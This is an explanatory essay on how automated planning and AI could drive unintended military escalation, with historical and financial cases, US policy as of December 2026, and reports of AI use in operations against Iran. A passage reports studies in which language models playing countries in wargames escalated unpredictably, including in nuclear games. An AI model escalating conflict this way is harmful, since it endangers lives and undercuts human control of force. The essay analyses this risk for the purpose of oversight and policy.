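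On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, which the warning system didn't take into account. But his reasoning would have failed against an enemy that began with five, so the case is better evidence for delay and independent checks than for trusting one person's list of what an enemy might do.

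### Two planners that misread each other

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two online booksellers asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first. After each round, both prices were

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

times what they had been, an increase of about 27%. A book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, and the higher price did reach $23.7 million before somebody intervened. Each rule made some sense alone, but neither allowed for the possibility that the other seller was also copying prices.

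Military planning programs could escalate in a similar way. Suppose two countries each have a program that sets the readiness of their missiles on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is a first strike. Each program treats any rise on the other side as preparation for an attack and goes one level higher. Country A moves its missiles out of their base to protect them, which counts as level 2. Neither program has an entry for a protective move, so B's goes to 3 and A's goes to 4. B then strikes. If each reply takes a minute, the strike comes three minutes after A moves its missiles. Requiring a six-hour meeting before each reply would stretch this to eighteen hours, giving officials time to telephone the other side.

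Adding "protective move" to both lists would help, but might not be enough. Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* how two sides that both prefer peace can each be tempted to strike first because each fears the other will. This can happen even when both lists are complete and no computers are involved.

The best-documented real cases come from finance. On 6 May 2010, an automated program was selling many US share-index contracts at a pace tied to trading volume. According to the regulators' joint report, high-speed traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

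The pause worked because both sides of every trade had to obey the exchange. In a war, a country that paused its defences for five seconds could not be sure that the enemy would do the same. Governments could agree in advance on a hotline or a waiting period, but each would want a way to check that the other had kept to the agreement.

Evidence from military settings is thinner. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. This was a single game, and its players were people imagining future machines. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024), copies of a language model played eight countries at once. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard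 to predict. Developers have since replaced those models, but the newer ones in Payne's nuclear games also escalated.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a missing option. A model might escalate because it fails to account for what the other side could do, because its training text is full of dramatic wars, or because the game rewards aggression. Researchers could test the effect of a missing option by running the same crisis twice, once with the protective move on both programs' lists and once without it.

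### What is known about AI in the war with Iran

The best-documented use of AI in US operations against Iran in 2026 is target processing, but the Pentagon hasn't said exactly what it used, so most of the detail comes from outside experts and unnamed sources. Montgomery told CBS News that the military was striking most of the thousand or so potential targets it processed each day, and that the next strike could follow in under four hours. He said AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis, with a human still in the loop. McLean described software that sorts through data to build target files, assign aircraft or missiles to the targets, and assess the damage.

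A source familiar with Claude, Anthropic's language model, told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. Other sources said only that the military was likely using AI, including Claude, in the operation. The United States was likely responsible for a strike that hit a girls' school on 28 February, but CBS News couldn't establish whether Claude played any part in it.

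There is much less evidence about planning. Montgomery said AI helped plan potential strikes, and former Pentagon officials said it can help the military play out scenarios and choose weapons. Choosing a weapon for a known target doesn't require listing everything Iran might do next. Bondar and Mande write that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for this work, was built for intelligence and targeting and doesn't provide the shared picture needed to plan missions.

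No official or expert in these accounts says which Iranian responses US planners had expected, so the accounts don't show whether the software or the staff failed to anticipate anything Iran did.

### The rules in December 2026

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that some autonomous weapons go through a senior review. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

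In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear from public reports whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the January 2023 edition is the latest whose text is clearly public.

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. People usually apply this definition to drones and missiles. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Bondar and Mande, who want faster adoption, would extend the term to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This would bring more planning software under review, though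 a program that only drafts options for a staff might still fall outside the definition.

Practice may be moving ahead of these rules. The April targeting doctrine envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes future systems. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to spread such systems across the forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for the command.

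Fewer people work on oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. Without monitoring, an error that should show within a day may go unnoticed for much longer.

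Congress may write stricter rules into law. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require ways for operators to supervise and stop autonomous systems, records of how they chose targets, and a register of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work "against adaptive adversaries", the kind of opponent that beat KataGo. But the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

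The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it isn't law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its own version of the bill in July. By mid-November the full Senate hadn't passed one, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

US commitments on AI and nuclear weapons are weaker than a ban. The defence act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. A later administration can change a posture review without asking Congress.

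In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement included no means of verification and did not specify what software may do before the decision. If one program issues a warning, another uses it to write three possible responses, and a president has ten minutes to choose among them, the president still makes the decision but may have little control over the options.

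The United Nations General Assembly has passed several resolutions on military AI, none of them binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks on lethal autonomous weapons and passed a broader resolution on AI in the military. In late 2025 it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the main negotiations in Geneva work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Those negotiations concern weapons that choose and attack targets, so they probably wouldn't cover a program that lists possible enemy moves for a general planning a war.
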